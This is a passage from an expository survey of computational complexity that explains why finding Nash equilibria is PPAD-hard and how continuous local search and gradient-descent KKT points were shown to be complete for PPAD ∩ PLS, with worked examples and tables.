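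Savani and von Stengel proved that Lemke–Howson takes exponentially many steps on some games. Goldberg reports the stronger result that finding any of the equilibria the algorithm finds is PSPACE-complete. As with local search, finding some solution may still be easier than finding a particular one.

### From paths to games

Proving that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard requires turning any two circuits S and P into a game in which every equilibrium reveals an end of a path. Daskalakis and colleagues did this for four or more players in a first version of their paper (2005), and two groups soon extended the result to three players. A few months later, Chen and Deng proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players as well. Many researchers had expected that case to be easier because techniques related to linear programming apply to it. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player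 Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof.

In the first step, Daskalakis and colleagues draw the End-of-Line graph inside a three-dimensional cube. They divide the cube into tiny cubes and give each tiny cube one of four colours, which shows the direction in which a function moves the points there. Colours 1, 2 and 3 each stand for a small step along a different axis, and colour 0 stands for a step back along all three. Most of the interior has colour 0, but a thin line runs through it, tracing the paths and cycles of the graph, and colours 1, 2 and 3 surround this line. All four colours meet only where the line ends, apart from the end that represents 0^n, and the function can have a fixed point only near a place where they all meet. The third dimension gives the paths room to pass each other without crossing.

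The second step turns the function into a game. A player with two actions, 0 and 1, can represent a number between 0 and 1 by the probability of choosing action 1. Three such players represent a point in the cube. Other players compute where the function sends that point, and the payoffs of the first three make them copy the result. In equilibrium, the point must equal its image.

The players compute using gadgets, small games that each perform one arithmetic operation. The gadget for halving a number has an input player, an output player and a control player, who choose action 1 with probabilities x, y and c.

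| Control player's action | Payoff to the control player | Payoff to the output player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 if the input player plays 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the output player plays 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 1 if the output player plays 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the output player plays 0, otherwise 0 |

So the output player earns 1 when its action differs from the control player's. The control player expects x/2 from action 0 and y from action 1.

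In every equilibrium y = x/2. If y were larger, the control player would choose 1 for certain, the output player would respond with 0, and y would be 0, which is not larger than x/2. If y were smaller, the control player would choose 0, the output player would respond with 1, and y would be 1, which is not smaller than x/2. With x = 0.6, for example, the output player must choose 1 with probability 0.3. The output player randomises only when indifferent, so the control player must choose each action half the time.

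Replacing the payoff of 1/2 with another number α gives a gadget that multiplies by α and caps the result at 1. Gadgets for sums, differences and products work the same way, except that the control player's payoff for action 0 depends on two input players. A gadget does not restrict the payoffs of its input players, so the output player of one gadget can be an input player of the next.

Comparing two numbers is more awkward. The comparison gadget outputs 0 if the first number is smaller and 1 if it is larger, but it may output anything if they are equal. No gadget can do better. Suppose one always output 1 in a tie. We could use it to compare x with 1/2, and use another gadget to set x to 1 minus the output. If the output were 1, x would be 0, so the output would have to be 0. If the output were 0, x would be 1, so the output would have to be 1. The game would have no equilibrium, contradicting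 Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues deal with this by evaluating the function at a cluster of nearby points and averaging the results, so that a few unreliable comparisons have little effect.

This game has a separate player for every gadget's output. The last step replaces them with only a few players. In the two-player version, each player has a pair of actions for every number they have to represent. The players play matching pennies for a large stake over which pair to choose, so each must choose all the pairs with nearly equal probability. The stake doesn't affect how a player divides the probability within a pair, and that division encodes a number. Much smaller payoffs then link the numbers as the gadgets do.

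Chen and colleagues reduce directly to a two-player game, without going through a many-player game first. Since each player's expected payoff is linear in the other player's probabilities, their circuits have no gate that multiplies two variables. Chen and colleagues show that the remaining operations suffice. Unlike ordinary circuits, these may contain cycles, so they can encode the condition that a point equals its own image.

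They also replace the three-dimensional cube with a grid that has only eight points along each side but about n/3 dimensions. The coordinates no longer need exponential precision, so the proof tolerates much larger errors. For every constant c > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player has n actions is PPAD-complete even for ε = 1/n^c. In games with many players, the problem remains hard for some constant values of ε.

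Finding a mixed equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in polymatrix games, which generalize network coordination games by letting the two players on an edge receive different payoffs. In a 2020 conference paper, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani proved this for trees. The extended version, *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard*, strengthens the result to paths, with at most four hundred actions per player. In their proof, each player simulates a whole layer of a circuit instead of a single gate.

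### Exact and approximate equilibria

The statement that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete means different things for two players and for more than two. With two players, it covers exact equilibria. Once we know which actions each player plays with positive probability, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations and inequalities in the probabilities. If the payoffs are rational, some equilibrium therefore has rational probabilities that can be written with polynomially many digits. The hard part is finding the right sets of actions, since two players with n actions each have about 2^(2n) combinations of sets.

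With three players, a player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear. Nash described a three-player poker game with rational payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. A few of the gadgets, connected in a loop, can also force an irrational probability by computing 1 − x² and feeding the result back to the player who represents x. In every equilibrium x = 1 − x², so x is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which no algorithm can write exactly as a fraction of integers.

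For three or more players, the PPAD-complete problem is therefore to find an ε-equilibrium. The input gives the accuracy 1/ε in binary, so ε can be exponentially small. Daskalakis and colleagues use a slightly stricter notion of ε-equilibrium, in which every action a player uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. The choice makes little difference, because a polynomial-time algorithm can convert the looser kind of equilibrium into the stricter kind, with some loss of accuracy.

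Etessami and Yannakakis showed that an ε-equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. In some three-player games, it can be as far as possible from every exact equilibrium, even when ε is exponentially small. Finding probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding which of two sums of square roots is larger. Two such sums can agree to a great many digits, and nobody has shown that the problem of comparing them is in NP.

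Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP, which contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function given by an arithmetic circuit. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. If the circuits may multiply a variable only by a constant, all the numbers stay rational and the class shrinks to PPAD. These restricted circuits are enough for two-player games, but the circuits for three players also multiply variables together.

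### Why the gadgets fail when payoffs are shared

The halving gadget needs players with conflicting aims. When the input player always plays 1, the control player does better by matching the output player, and the output player does better by not matching, so the two are playing a version of matching pennies. If both start at 0, the output player gains 1 by switching to 1, and the control player then gains 1/2 by switching to 1. The output player gains another 1 by switching back to 0, and the control player gains another 1/2 by switching back too. Both are back at 0, but their gains add up to 3. A potential would have to rise by 3 and also return to its original value, which is impossible, so the gadget can't be part of any potential game.

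No choice of payoffs would make the halving gadget work in a potential game. When its input is 1, the gadget must make a two-action player choose 1 with probability 1/2 in every equilibrium, but a potential game always has a pure equilibrium, in which every player chooses 1 with probability 0 or 1. The matching-pennies game used to represent many players with two fails for a similar reason. If both players won the stake for choosing the same pair, they could settle on one pair and ignore all the others.

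The gadgets also rely on influence that runs in one direction. When the input player switches from 0 to 1, the control player's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 falls by 1/2, while the control player has no effect on the input player's payoff. In a potential game, both effects equal the same combination of four values of Φ:

Φ(1, 1) − Φ(1, 0) − Φ(0, 1) + Φ(0, 0).

In a potential game, if the input player's choice changes the control player's incentive by some amount, the control player's choice must change the input player's incentive by the same amount. Reading the number encoded in the input player's strategy can therefore change that number.

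The fixed-point problem is also an obstacle. In a potential game, the players' incentives are the slopes of a single function, the potential. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, point out that the functions in the earlier hardness proofs need not move points along the slope of any function. For example, a function that moves points forward along the paths of an End-of-Line graph would also move them around its cycles, and no potential can increase all the way around a cycle. When they wrote, no game known to be hard for mixed equilibria had a potential.

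*Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) gets around the problem of two-way influence. In its construction, players simulate a circuit, and each shares payoffs with the players whose outputs it reads and with the players who read its own output. Each player has more at stake with the players it reads from, so computing correctly gives it a higher payoff than adjusting its answer to suit the players who read it. But the stakes shrink exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

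## Being in both classes and being hard for both

Nash's theorem and the existence of a maximum of the potential each independently guarantee that a potential game has a mixed equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein observe that PPAD captures Nash's proof and PLS captures the argument from the potential. Each proof yields a reduction, so the search for a mixed equilibrium lies in both classes. This does not imply that the search is hard for both, and it probably is not.

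### Two ways to find the same equilibrium

*Continuous Local Search* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2011) gave this argument for congestion games, including those on networks, and for network coordination games. To put the problem in PLS, we search for a pure equilibrium. To put it in PPAD, we ignore the potential and use Nash's function and a subdivision of the mixed profiles to reduce the problem to End-of-Line.

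Both reductions need a suitable description of the game. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) places pure equilibria of congestion games in PLS provided that the delays are computable in polynomial time and the strategies are either listed explicitly or allow an efficient test of whether a player can improve.

The proof of membership in PPAD also relies on being able to compute expected payoffs under mixed strategies efficiently. This is easy in a congestion game, because an algorithm can find the probability that a resource has a given number of users by adding one player at a time.

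Expected payoffs can be much harder to compute when a circuit describes the game. Suppose every player's payoff is 1 if the players' actions satisfy a logical formula and 0 otherwise. If all players randomise evenly between two actions, the expected payoff is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it means counting the satisfying assignments. Nobody knows an efficient way to count them, or even to check mixed equilibria of such games in general.

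The required precision also matters. A potential game always has a pure equilibrium, which is exact and easy to write down, but the PPAD method may not find it and in general gives only an ε-equilibrium. In a network coordination game, an algorithm can convert an ε-equilibrium with small enough ε into an exact one, because the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know which actions the players use. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore ask for exact equilibria in these games and in network congestion games with delays proportional to the number of users.

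The problem can be hard only if the permitted error ε is very small. In an identical-interest game with payoffs between 0 and 1, every switch that gains a player more than ε also raises the potential by more than ε, so the players run out of such switches after fewer than 1/ε steps. For ε = 1/1000 this is fewer than a thousand steps, but for ε = 2^(−100) the bound is 2^100, which is too large to be useful.

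### What hardness for both classes would imply

Suppose that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game were PPAD-hard. Then we could efficiently turn any End-of-Line instance into a congestion game in which every mixed equilibrium decodes to an end of a path. But finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is also in PLS, so it reduces to Iter. Composing the two reductions would reduce End-of-Line to Iter. Since every problem in PPAD reduces to End-of-Line, PPAD would be contained in PLS.

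This would mean we could recast every End-of-Line problem as a search in which each step improves an easily computed value, which nobody knows how to do.

If a problem in PPAD ∩ PLS were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would reduce to a problem in PLS, so PPAD would be contained in PLS. Likewise, if it were PLS-hard, every problem in PLS would reduce to it and from there to End-of-Line, so PLS would be contained in PPAD. If it were hard for both classes, the classes would be equal.

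So if finding a mixed equilibrium of these games is both PPAD-hard and PLS-hard, then PPAD = PLS. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, Ghosh and Hollender (2024) note that their equilibrium problem lies in CLS, a class now known to equal PPAD ∩ PLS, and treat this as ruling out PPAD-hardness. That follows only if PPAD is not contained in PLS.

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is hard for the intersection of PPAD and PLS, meaning that every problem in both classes reduces to it. This is weaker than PPAD-hardness or PLS-hardness, because fewer problems have to reduce to it. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is also hard for the intersection because it is PPAD-hard, and so is finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game, because it is PLS-hard. Unlike those two problems, finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game also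 belongs to the intersection, so it is complete for the intersection.

### Solving either instance and solving both

Two artificial problems show the contrast precisely. Each takes as input an End-of-Line instance and an Iter instance, which may be unrelated. "Solve either" requires a solution to one of the two instances, whichever the solver chooses, while "Solve both" requires a solution to each.

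For example, we can pair the eight-node graph used to introduce End-of-Line, whose solutions are 7, 1 and 4, with the eight-point Iter example, whose solutions are 3 and 7. "Solve either" then has five answers, three for the graph and two for Iter. "Solve both" has six, because any of the three can go with any of the two. "Solve both" is still at least as hard, because each of its six answers contains two answers to "solve either".

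Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove that "solve either" is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. The input is an End-of-Line instance and an Iter instance, and a solution to either one is an acceptable answer. The problem is in PPAD because we can reduce it to End-of-Line by discarding the Iter instance, and it is in PLS because we can reduce it to Iter by discarding the End-of-Line instance.

To show hardness, let C be any problem in the intersection and x an input of C. Membership in PPAD gives a reduction from C to End-of-Line, and membership in PLS gives one from C to Iter. We apply both reductions to x and give the resulting instances to a solver for "solve either", which returns a solution to one of them. The decoder of the corresponding reduction then turns that solution into a solution to x.

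An intersection of two classes does not obviously have a complete problem. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou contrast PPAD ∩ PLS with NP ∩ coNP, which is unlikely to have one for much the same reason as TFNP. Every input of an NP ∩ coNP problem must have a short proof of exactly one answer, yes or no, and there is no general way to check this from a description of the problem. "Solve either" avoids this difficulty because any instance of one problem paired with any instance of the other is a valid input.

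Fearnley and colleagues point out that if we pair any input of a PPAD-complete problem with any input of a PLS-complete one, an efficient algorithm for "solve either" would always solve at least one of the two. But we couldn't choose which, so the algorithm might not give us an efficient method for all of PPAD or all of PLS. Assuming that the intersection contains hard problems is therefore a stronger assumption than assuming that PPAD and PLS each do.

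"Solve both" is also a total search problem, since each instance has a solution that is easy to check. It is PPAD-hard because we can pair any End-of-Line instance with a fixed Iter instance, such as the eight-point example, and ignore the Iter part of the answer. It is PLS-hard for the same reason, with a fixed End-of-Line instance. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore give efficient algorithms for every problem in both classes. Nobody knows whether it lies in either class. If it were in PPAD, all of PLS would be too, because it is PLS-hard. Likewise, if it were in PLS, all of PPAD would be too.

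The table applies the same reasoning to the equilibrium problems. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Problem | In PPAD? | In PLS? | PPAD-hard? | PLS-hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium, general two-player game | yes | only if PPAD ⊆ PLS | yes | only if PLS ⊆ PPAD |
| Pure equilibrium, congestion game | only if PLS ⊆ PPAD | yes | only if PPAD ⊆ PLS | yes |
| Mixed equilibrium, congestion game | yes | yes | only if PPAD ⊆ PLS | only if PLS ⊆ PPAD |
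| Solve either | yes | yes | only if PPAD ⊆ PLS | only if PLS ⊆ PPAD |
| Solve both | only if PLS ⊆ PPAD | only if PPAD ⊆ PLS | yes | yes |

"Solve either" shows that the intersection has a complete problem, but we learn little about games from it. Until 2020, the only problems known to be complete for PPAD ∩ PLS were like this one, made by combining a PPAD-complete problem with a PLS-complete one.

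### The half-and-half equilibrium

The Max-Cut game, in which every player receives the weight of the cut, shows why the PLS-completeness proofs for pure equilibria do not also prove hardness for mixed ones.

Suppose every player chooses each side with probability 1/2. Whichever side a player v chooses, each neighbour is on the other side with probability 1/2, so v's edges add half their total weight to the expected cut. The choice does not affect the other edges. Every player is therefore indifferent between the two sides, so this profile is an equilibrium for every graph and every choice of weights.

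In the triangle with weights ab = 3, bc = 2 and ac = 1, the half-and-half profile gives each of the four possible cuts probability 1/4. Their weights are 0, 3, 4 and 5, so the expected payoff is 12/4 = 3, which is half the total weight of 6. If a always plays Left while b and c keep randomising, each edge still crosses the cut with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is still 3. The same holds if a always plays Right, or if b or c deviates instead.

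The equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential, like the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game in the introduction. No player can change the expected cut of 3 by deviating alone. If player a raises their probability of Right by s and player b lowers theirs by s, the expected cut rises to 3 + 6s². If both raise their probabilities by s, it falls to 3 − 6s².

Suppose we reuse the reduction from local Max-Cut, with this game as the output of the instance map. A solver for mixed equilibria may always return the half-and-half profile, so the decoder would have to turn that profile into a locally optimal cut. If it could do so in polynomial time, we could give it the profile ourselves, without a solver, and solve local Max-Cut efficiently. Every problem in PLS would then have an efficient algorithm.

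A natural decoder to try is one that rounds the probabilities. We go through the players in some order, and each commits to the better side, given the choices already made and assuming the rest each pick a side with probability 1/2. The expected payoff never falls, so the final cut has at least half the total weight.

In the triangle, suppose the order is c, a, b. Player c picks Left, which leaves the expected payoff at 3. Player a then picks Right to separate from c, which raises it to 3.5. Player b picks Left to separate from a, for a final payoff of 4. This profile is not an equilibrium, because c can now switch to Right and raise the payoff to 5. An early choice can become a mistake once later players have chosen. Repairing such mistakes one at a time is local search, which can take exponentially many steps.

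Changing the game slightly doesn't necessarily remove the easy equilibrium. Suppose everyone in the triangle receives an extra 1 whenever a is on the left. Player a is no longer indifferent at the half-and-half profile, but a new mixed equilibrium exists close by, in which a, b and c choose Right with probabilities 2/3, 5/12 and 1/4. In expectation, a cuts 3 · (7/12 − 5/12) + 1 · (3/4 − 1/4) = 1 more weight on the right than on the left, which offsets the lost bonus. Players b and c are also indifferent.

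We can find this equilibrium by solving three linear equations, one for each player being indifferent between the two sides. With a bonus of 3, the same equations give c a probability of −1/4 of choosing Right, which is impossible, so at least one player must play a pure strategy in every equilibrium. For large games of this kind, the hard part is finding out which players randomise and which sides the others choose.

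The half-and-half equilibrium is still an equilibrium when Max-Cut is translated into a congestion game, where a player's cost is the total weight of their edges to neighbours on the same side. If everyone in the triangle randomises evenly, the expected costs are 2 for a, 2.5 for b and 1.5 for c, whichever side they choose.

Babichenko and Rubinstein describe this as a general weakness of the earlier reductions for pure equilibria. Those reductions start from discrete objects such as graphs and produce games with spurious mixed equilibria. A hardness proof for the mixed problem has to decode every equilibrium, including the saddle points.

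The half-and-half argument does not make mixed equilibria easy to find in all network coordination games, because it depends on a symmetry between the two sides of a cut that most payoff tables lack. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games and Network Coordination Games* (2022) still described both a polynomial-time algorithm for the mixed problem and completeness for PPAD ∩ PLS as open possibilities. The proof of completeness came in 2026.

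### The classes side by side

In their slides on gradient descent, Fearnley and colleagues match each class with a typical algorithm. For the intersection, the table lists gradient descent, which minimises a function by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction where the function falls fastest.

| | PLS | PPAD | PPAD ∩ PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why a solution exists** | repeated improvement must stop | a path with a start must have an end | both arguments apply |
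| **What progress means** | an easily computed value improves | one more step along a path, with no known quick way to measure the distance covered | a continuous step improves a continuous function |
| **Typical algorithm** | local search | path following, such as Lemke–Howson | gradient descent |
| **Complete game problem** | pure equilibrium of a congestion game | mixed equilibrium of a two-player game | mixed equilibrium of a congestion game |

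The entries for the intersection in the second and third rows are not obvious. The "solve either" problem involves no continuous function, so the proof that it can be reduced to gradient descent was a surprise.

### Black-box separations

The claim that mixed equilibria are not hard for both classes depends on PPAD and PLS being different, which nobody can currently prove outright. If P = NP, every total search problem has an efficient algorithm, so the two classes are equal and mixed equilibria are trivially hard for both. A proof that the classes differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers study a black-box model as a proxy.

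In the black-box model, an algorithm can't see the circuits. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (Göös, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) treats the input as a very long string, such as a complete list of the predecessors and successors of all 2^n nodes. An algorithm reads the string one bit at a time and counts as efficient if it reads a number of bits polynomial in n. A reduction must compute each bit of the new instance, and decode each solution, under the same restriction.

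In this model, neither class contains the other. Morioka proved in 2001 that PPAD is not contained in PLS. Buresh-Oppenheim and Morioka proved in 2004 that PLS is not contained in PPA, a class that resembles PPAD but uses undirected graphs. Since PPA contains PPAD, PLS is not contained in PPAD either. Göös and colleagues later proved that PLS is not contained in PPP, the class based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that a function from n + 1 objects to n objects must map two of them to the same object. With this result, researchers knew all the black-box containments among the classes defined by the 1990s.

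Results of this kind often come from proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be in a given formal system. For a fixed number of nodes, we can write a set of logical clauses stating that a graph has no solution. A solution always exists, so the clauses contradict one another. For any particular graph, some clause is false, and finding a false clause amounts to finding a solution. A search problem has an efficient black-box reduction to a class if the matching formal system has a small enough proof that the clauses contradict one another.

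PLS matches the proof system Resolution, which derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". PPAD matches a form of Nullstellensatz, which turns the clauses into polynomial equations and combines them until they give 1 = 0.

The algebraic proof for End-of-Line gives each node a score equal to its number of outgoing edges minus its number of incoming edges. The scores sum to 0 because each edge adds 1 to the node where it starts and subtracts 1 from the node where it ends. In the eight-node graph, nodes 0 and 4 have score 1, nodes 7 and 1 have score −1, and the others have score 0. If node 0 were the only end of a path, the scores would sum to 1, giving the contradiction 1 = 0.

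Resolution has no comparably small proof of this contradiction, which is why PPAD is not contained in PLS in this model. In the other direction, PLS is based on the principle that every directed graph without cycles has a sink. Resolution can easily refute the statement that such a graph has no sink, but Nullstellensatz needs polynomials of high degree to do so.

These separations don't rule out a reduction that exploits how the circuits compute their outputs. But Göös and colleagues point out that every known containment between these classes also holds in the black-box model, including the recent proofs that classes once thought different are equal. Existing techniques therefore can't show that PPAD is contained in PLS. Ghosh and Hollender give the same reason for believing that the intersection is smaller than PPAD.

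The results above concern deterministic reductions. *Randomized separations in black-box TFNP* (2026) studies reductions that may make random choices, and its main theorem applies to PPP, PPAD and PPA.

A separation between PPAD and PLS doesn't by itself make their intersection hard, because two classes can each contain hard problems that the other lacks while sharing only easy ones.

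## Continuous local search and the proof that it equals the intersection

"Solve either" is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, but it is a poor starting point for proofs about games. Its two halves are unrelated, and nobody would want to solve it for its own sake. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou restated both halves as questions about functions on a cube, which makes it easier to see why the combination is odd.

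The PPAD half becomes a search for an approximate fixed point of a continuous map from the cube [0, 1]³ to itself. The PLS half has another map from the cube to itself, whose output is a candidate for a better point, and a continuous potential that assigns each point a score. The task is to find a point where the map improves the potential by at most a small amount. This map need not be continuous, because a solution is guaranteed by the fact that the potential can't improve forever. "Solve either" therefore involves three functions, and the first is unrelated to the other two. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found this awkward and asked what happens if both halves use the same map.

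### One map and one potential

The result is a problem called Continuous Localopt. The input consists of a precision ε > 0, a constant L > 0, and circuits for a map g from [0, 1]³ to itself and a potential p from [0, 1]³ to [0, 1]. Both functions should be Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which limits how fast they can change. For all points x and y,

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ and |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

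Lower values of p are better, and the task is to find a point x where g no longer lowers p by more than ε:

p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε.

CLS, short for continuous local search, is the class of total search problems that reduce to this one.

| Class | Must the map be continuous? | Is there a potential? |
|---|---|---|
| PPAD | yes | no |
| PLS | no | yes |
| CLS | yes | yes |

Every problem in CLS is in both PLS and PPAD. For PLS, we round the points of the cube to a fine grid and search for a local minimum of p, using g to choose the moves. For PPAD, we ignore p and look for a point x that g moves by at most ε/L. Since p is L-Lipschitz, its values at x and g(x) differ by at most L · ε/L = ε, so x is a solution.

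Nobody knows a quick way to tell from a circuit whether a function satisfies a Lipschitz condition. Any pair of points that violates one of the two conditions therefore also counts as a solution under the definition.

The original definition was flawed because its circuits could use repeated multiplication to produce numbers too long for any computer to write down. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 100 times gives a number with more than 2^100 binary digits. In a 2020 corrigendum, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou added an input that limits the length of the numbers. Fearnley and colleagues instead allow only a few multiplications of one variable quantity by another on any path through the circuit to an output.

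Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that CLS contains the search for mixed equilibria in congestion games and network coordination games. They conjectured that CLS is smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS because a single map must meet both requirements, and most researchers agreed. By 2020, researchers knew of only two complete problems for CLS, both based on Banach's theorem that a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has a fixed point.

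### KKT points and gradient descent

Gradient descent is one such map. To minimise a function f, it moves from a point x to x − η∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of f at x and η is a fixed step size. To keep the search within a box such as [0, 1]², projected gradient descent replaces every coordinate below 0 with 0 and every coordinate above 1 with 1 after each step.

Projected gradient descent stays at x exactly when x is a KKT point. For a minimisation problem on this box, that means the following for every coordinate:

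- If the coordinate is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope in its direction is 0.
- If the coordinate is 0, the slope is at least 0, so f could only fall by leaving the box.
- If the coordinate is 1, the slope is at most 0, for the same reason.

An ε-KKT point may miss each of these conditions by up to ε. (Measuring the error of all the coordinates together gives an equally hard problem.)

Take f(x, y) = x² + xy − x. Its slope is 2x + y − 1 in the x direction and x in the y direction. If x is positive, the slope in y is positive, so y must be 0. The slope in x is then 2x − 1, which gives the KKT point (1/2, 0). If x is 0, the slope in x is y − 1, which is at least 0 only when y = 1. Both slopes are 0 at (0, 1), so it is the only other KKT point.

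Starting from the centre of the box with step size 1/2, projected gradient descent reaches the first of these points in four steps.

| Point | Slope in x | Slope in y | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | −1/4 | 1/4 | −0.125 |
| (3/8, 1/8) | −1/8 | 3/8 | −0.188 |
| (7/16, 0) | −1/8 | 7/16 | −0.246 |
| (1/2, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

At (1/2, 0) the slope in y is still 1/2. The next step would take y to −1/4, but the projection sets it back to 0. If the search starts at (0, 1), where f is 0, it never moves, although f is lower at nearby points such as (0.1, 0.8).

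In practice, gradient descent needs a stopping rule. It can stop when a step lowers f by at most ε, a PLS-style test, or when a step moves the point by at most ε, a PPAD-style test. Fearnley and colleagues prove that these two versions and the problem of finding an ε-KKT point all reduce to one another, with some change in the precision.

One of these reductions uses the step size 1/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant for f and its gradient. A step of length d then lowers f by at least Ld²/2. If a step lowers f by no more than ε²/(8L), its length is at most ε/(2L). The gradient barely changes over this distance, so the step's endpoint is an ε-KKT point.

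All three problems are in CLS, since we can use f as the potential and one step of projected gradient descent as the map. To prove that CLS contains all of PPAD ∩ PLS, we therefore only need to reduce "solve either" to finding a KKT point.

### Drawing the graph as valleys and ridges

Fearnley and colleagues start from an End-of-Line instance with 2^n nodes and an Iter instance with 2^m points. They build a function f on a square, and we can picture f as the height of a landscape. Every approximate KKT point of f must give a solution to one of the two instances.

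The proof first divides the square into 2^n × 2^n big squares and places the nodes of the End-of-Line graph along the diagonal, with the known source in the bottom-left corner. For convenience, x and y run from 0 to N = 2^(n+m+4), and the construction is scaled down to the unit square at the end.

An edge to a higher-numbered node becomes a valley that runs right and then up, while an edge to a lower-numbered node becomes a ridge that runs left and then down. The rest of the landscape slopes gently towards the bottom-left corner.

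| Part of the landscape | Height f(x, y) | In the direction of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | x + y | – |
| Valley | −x − y − 10 | falls |
| Ridge | −x − y + 4N + 10 | rises |

These formulas keep every valley below the open ground and every ridge above it. Using valleys for all edges would not work, because an End-of-Line graph may contain cycles and a function cannot keep decreasing all the way around a cycle.

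In the eight-node graph used to introduce End-of-Line, the edges from 0 to 5, 2 to 7 and 3 to 6 become valleys, and those from 5 to 2, 4 to 1 and 6 to 3 become ridges.

Where a valley stops in open ground, it reaches its lowest point, and where a ridge stops, it reaches its highest, so f has a KKT point in both places. A valley that starts in open ground also creates a KKT point, because the valley falls to the right while the open ground falls to the left, and the slope is zero somewhere in between. The same happens where a ridge starts. These KKT points are harmless because they lie in the squares of nodes 7, 4 and 1, which are the solutions of the End-of-Line instance.

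The known source needs special treatment because it starts a path and would create a KKT point, but it is not a solution. The open ground is lowest in the same corner of the square, which would create a second unwanted KKT point. The construction brings these two points so close together that they cancel, and no KKT point remains in that big square.

Paths may also have to cross. Valleys lie only below the diagonal and ridges only above it, so a valley never crosses a ridge. Where two valleys would cross, one arrives from the left and the other from below. Fearnley and colleagues use a trick due to Chen and Deng, turning the first upwards and the second to the right so the valleys never touch. This changes which start connects to which end but creates no new ends, so the construction doesn't need the third dimension used in the reduction from End-of-Line to games.

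The landscape has exponentially many big squares, but a small circuit can compute its height at any point. For example, whether a valley passes through the big square in column a and row b depends only on the successor of b and the predecessor of a, which the circuits of the End-of-Line instance compute.

### Hiding the points where valleys meet ridges

If a path enters a node from a lower-numbered node and leaves to a higher-numbered one, two valleys meet there and a simple bend connects them. Two ridges connect in the same way. But in the example, a valley meets a ridge at nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6. At node 5, the valley comes in from 0 and the ridge goes out to 2. A KKT point is unavoidable at each of these four nodes, and none of them is a solution. An algorithm could return such a point after examining only one node and its neighbours, which would give no information about where a path ends.

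Fearnley and colleagues use the Iter instance to solve this problem. They can't remove the KKT point, but they can make it as hard to find as a solution of Iter. Next to each meeting point they build a gadget called a PLS-Labyrinth, with the points of the Iter instance along its diagonal. At a node such as 5, the points are numbered from right to left, and the labyrinth is on top of the ridge that leaves the node.

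For every point u that the circuit C moves forward, a narrow path leaves the ridge and runs up to u's place on the diagonal. It consists of a deep valley with a ridge along its left side. What happens at the diagonal depends on whether u solves the Iter instance:

- If C also moves C(u) forward, u is not a solution. The path turns left and continues as a plain valley until it flows into the path that belongs to C(u).
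- If C leaves C(u) where it is, u is a solution. The path stops there, which creates a KKT point.

The path for point 1 starts at the meeting point and replaces the KKT point that would otherwise be there. This path always exists because C moves point 1 forward.

Iter has no predecessor circuit, and many points may lead to the same one, so its paths must be able to merge. This causes no trouble because the plain valleys in the labyrinth fall to the left, as the open ground does, and can therefore start anywhere without creating a KKT point. A valley that has to cross one of the upward paths can flow into that path and start again on the other side.

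Nodes such as 2 and 3, whose neighbours both have higher numbers, get the same labyrinth rotated by 180 degrees and with its heights inverted. This turns valleys into ridges and minima into maxima, but a KKT point in the interior of the square remains a KKT point.

We can combine the eight-node graph with the eight-point Iter example, whose solutions are 3 and 7. In each labyrinth, the paths for points 1, 4 and 5 join other paths, and those for 3 and 7 stop. The landscape can have KKT points in only eleven places: the squares of nodes 7, 4 and 1, and two places in each of the four labyrinths. The decoder only has to check where the KKT point lies.

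The labyrinth works only where a KKT point is already unavoidable, and the End-of-Line paths provide such places. Anywhere else, its first path would start from nothing, creating a new KKT point that is easy to find. The labyrinth on its own therefore does not prove that finding KKT points is PLS-hard. This limitation is expected, because PLS-hardness would imply that PPAD contains PLS.

### Smoothness, precision and dimension

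The construction so far gives a height and a downhill direction only at grid points. Fearnley and colleagues fill each small grid square with a polynomial of degree three in each variable, which matches the heights and slopes at the corners. Connecting the heights by straight lines would leave creases where the slope jumps.

They then have to rule out new KKT points inside the small squares. Suppose both ends of an edge have slope −1/2 and the height drops by d from one end to the other. At a fraction t of the way along the edge, the slope is

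−1/2 − 3t(1 − t)(2d − 1).

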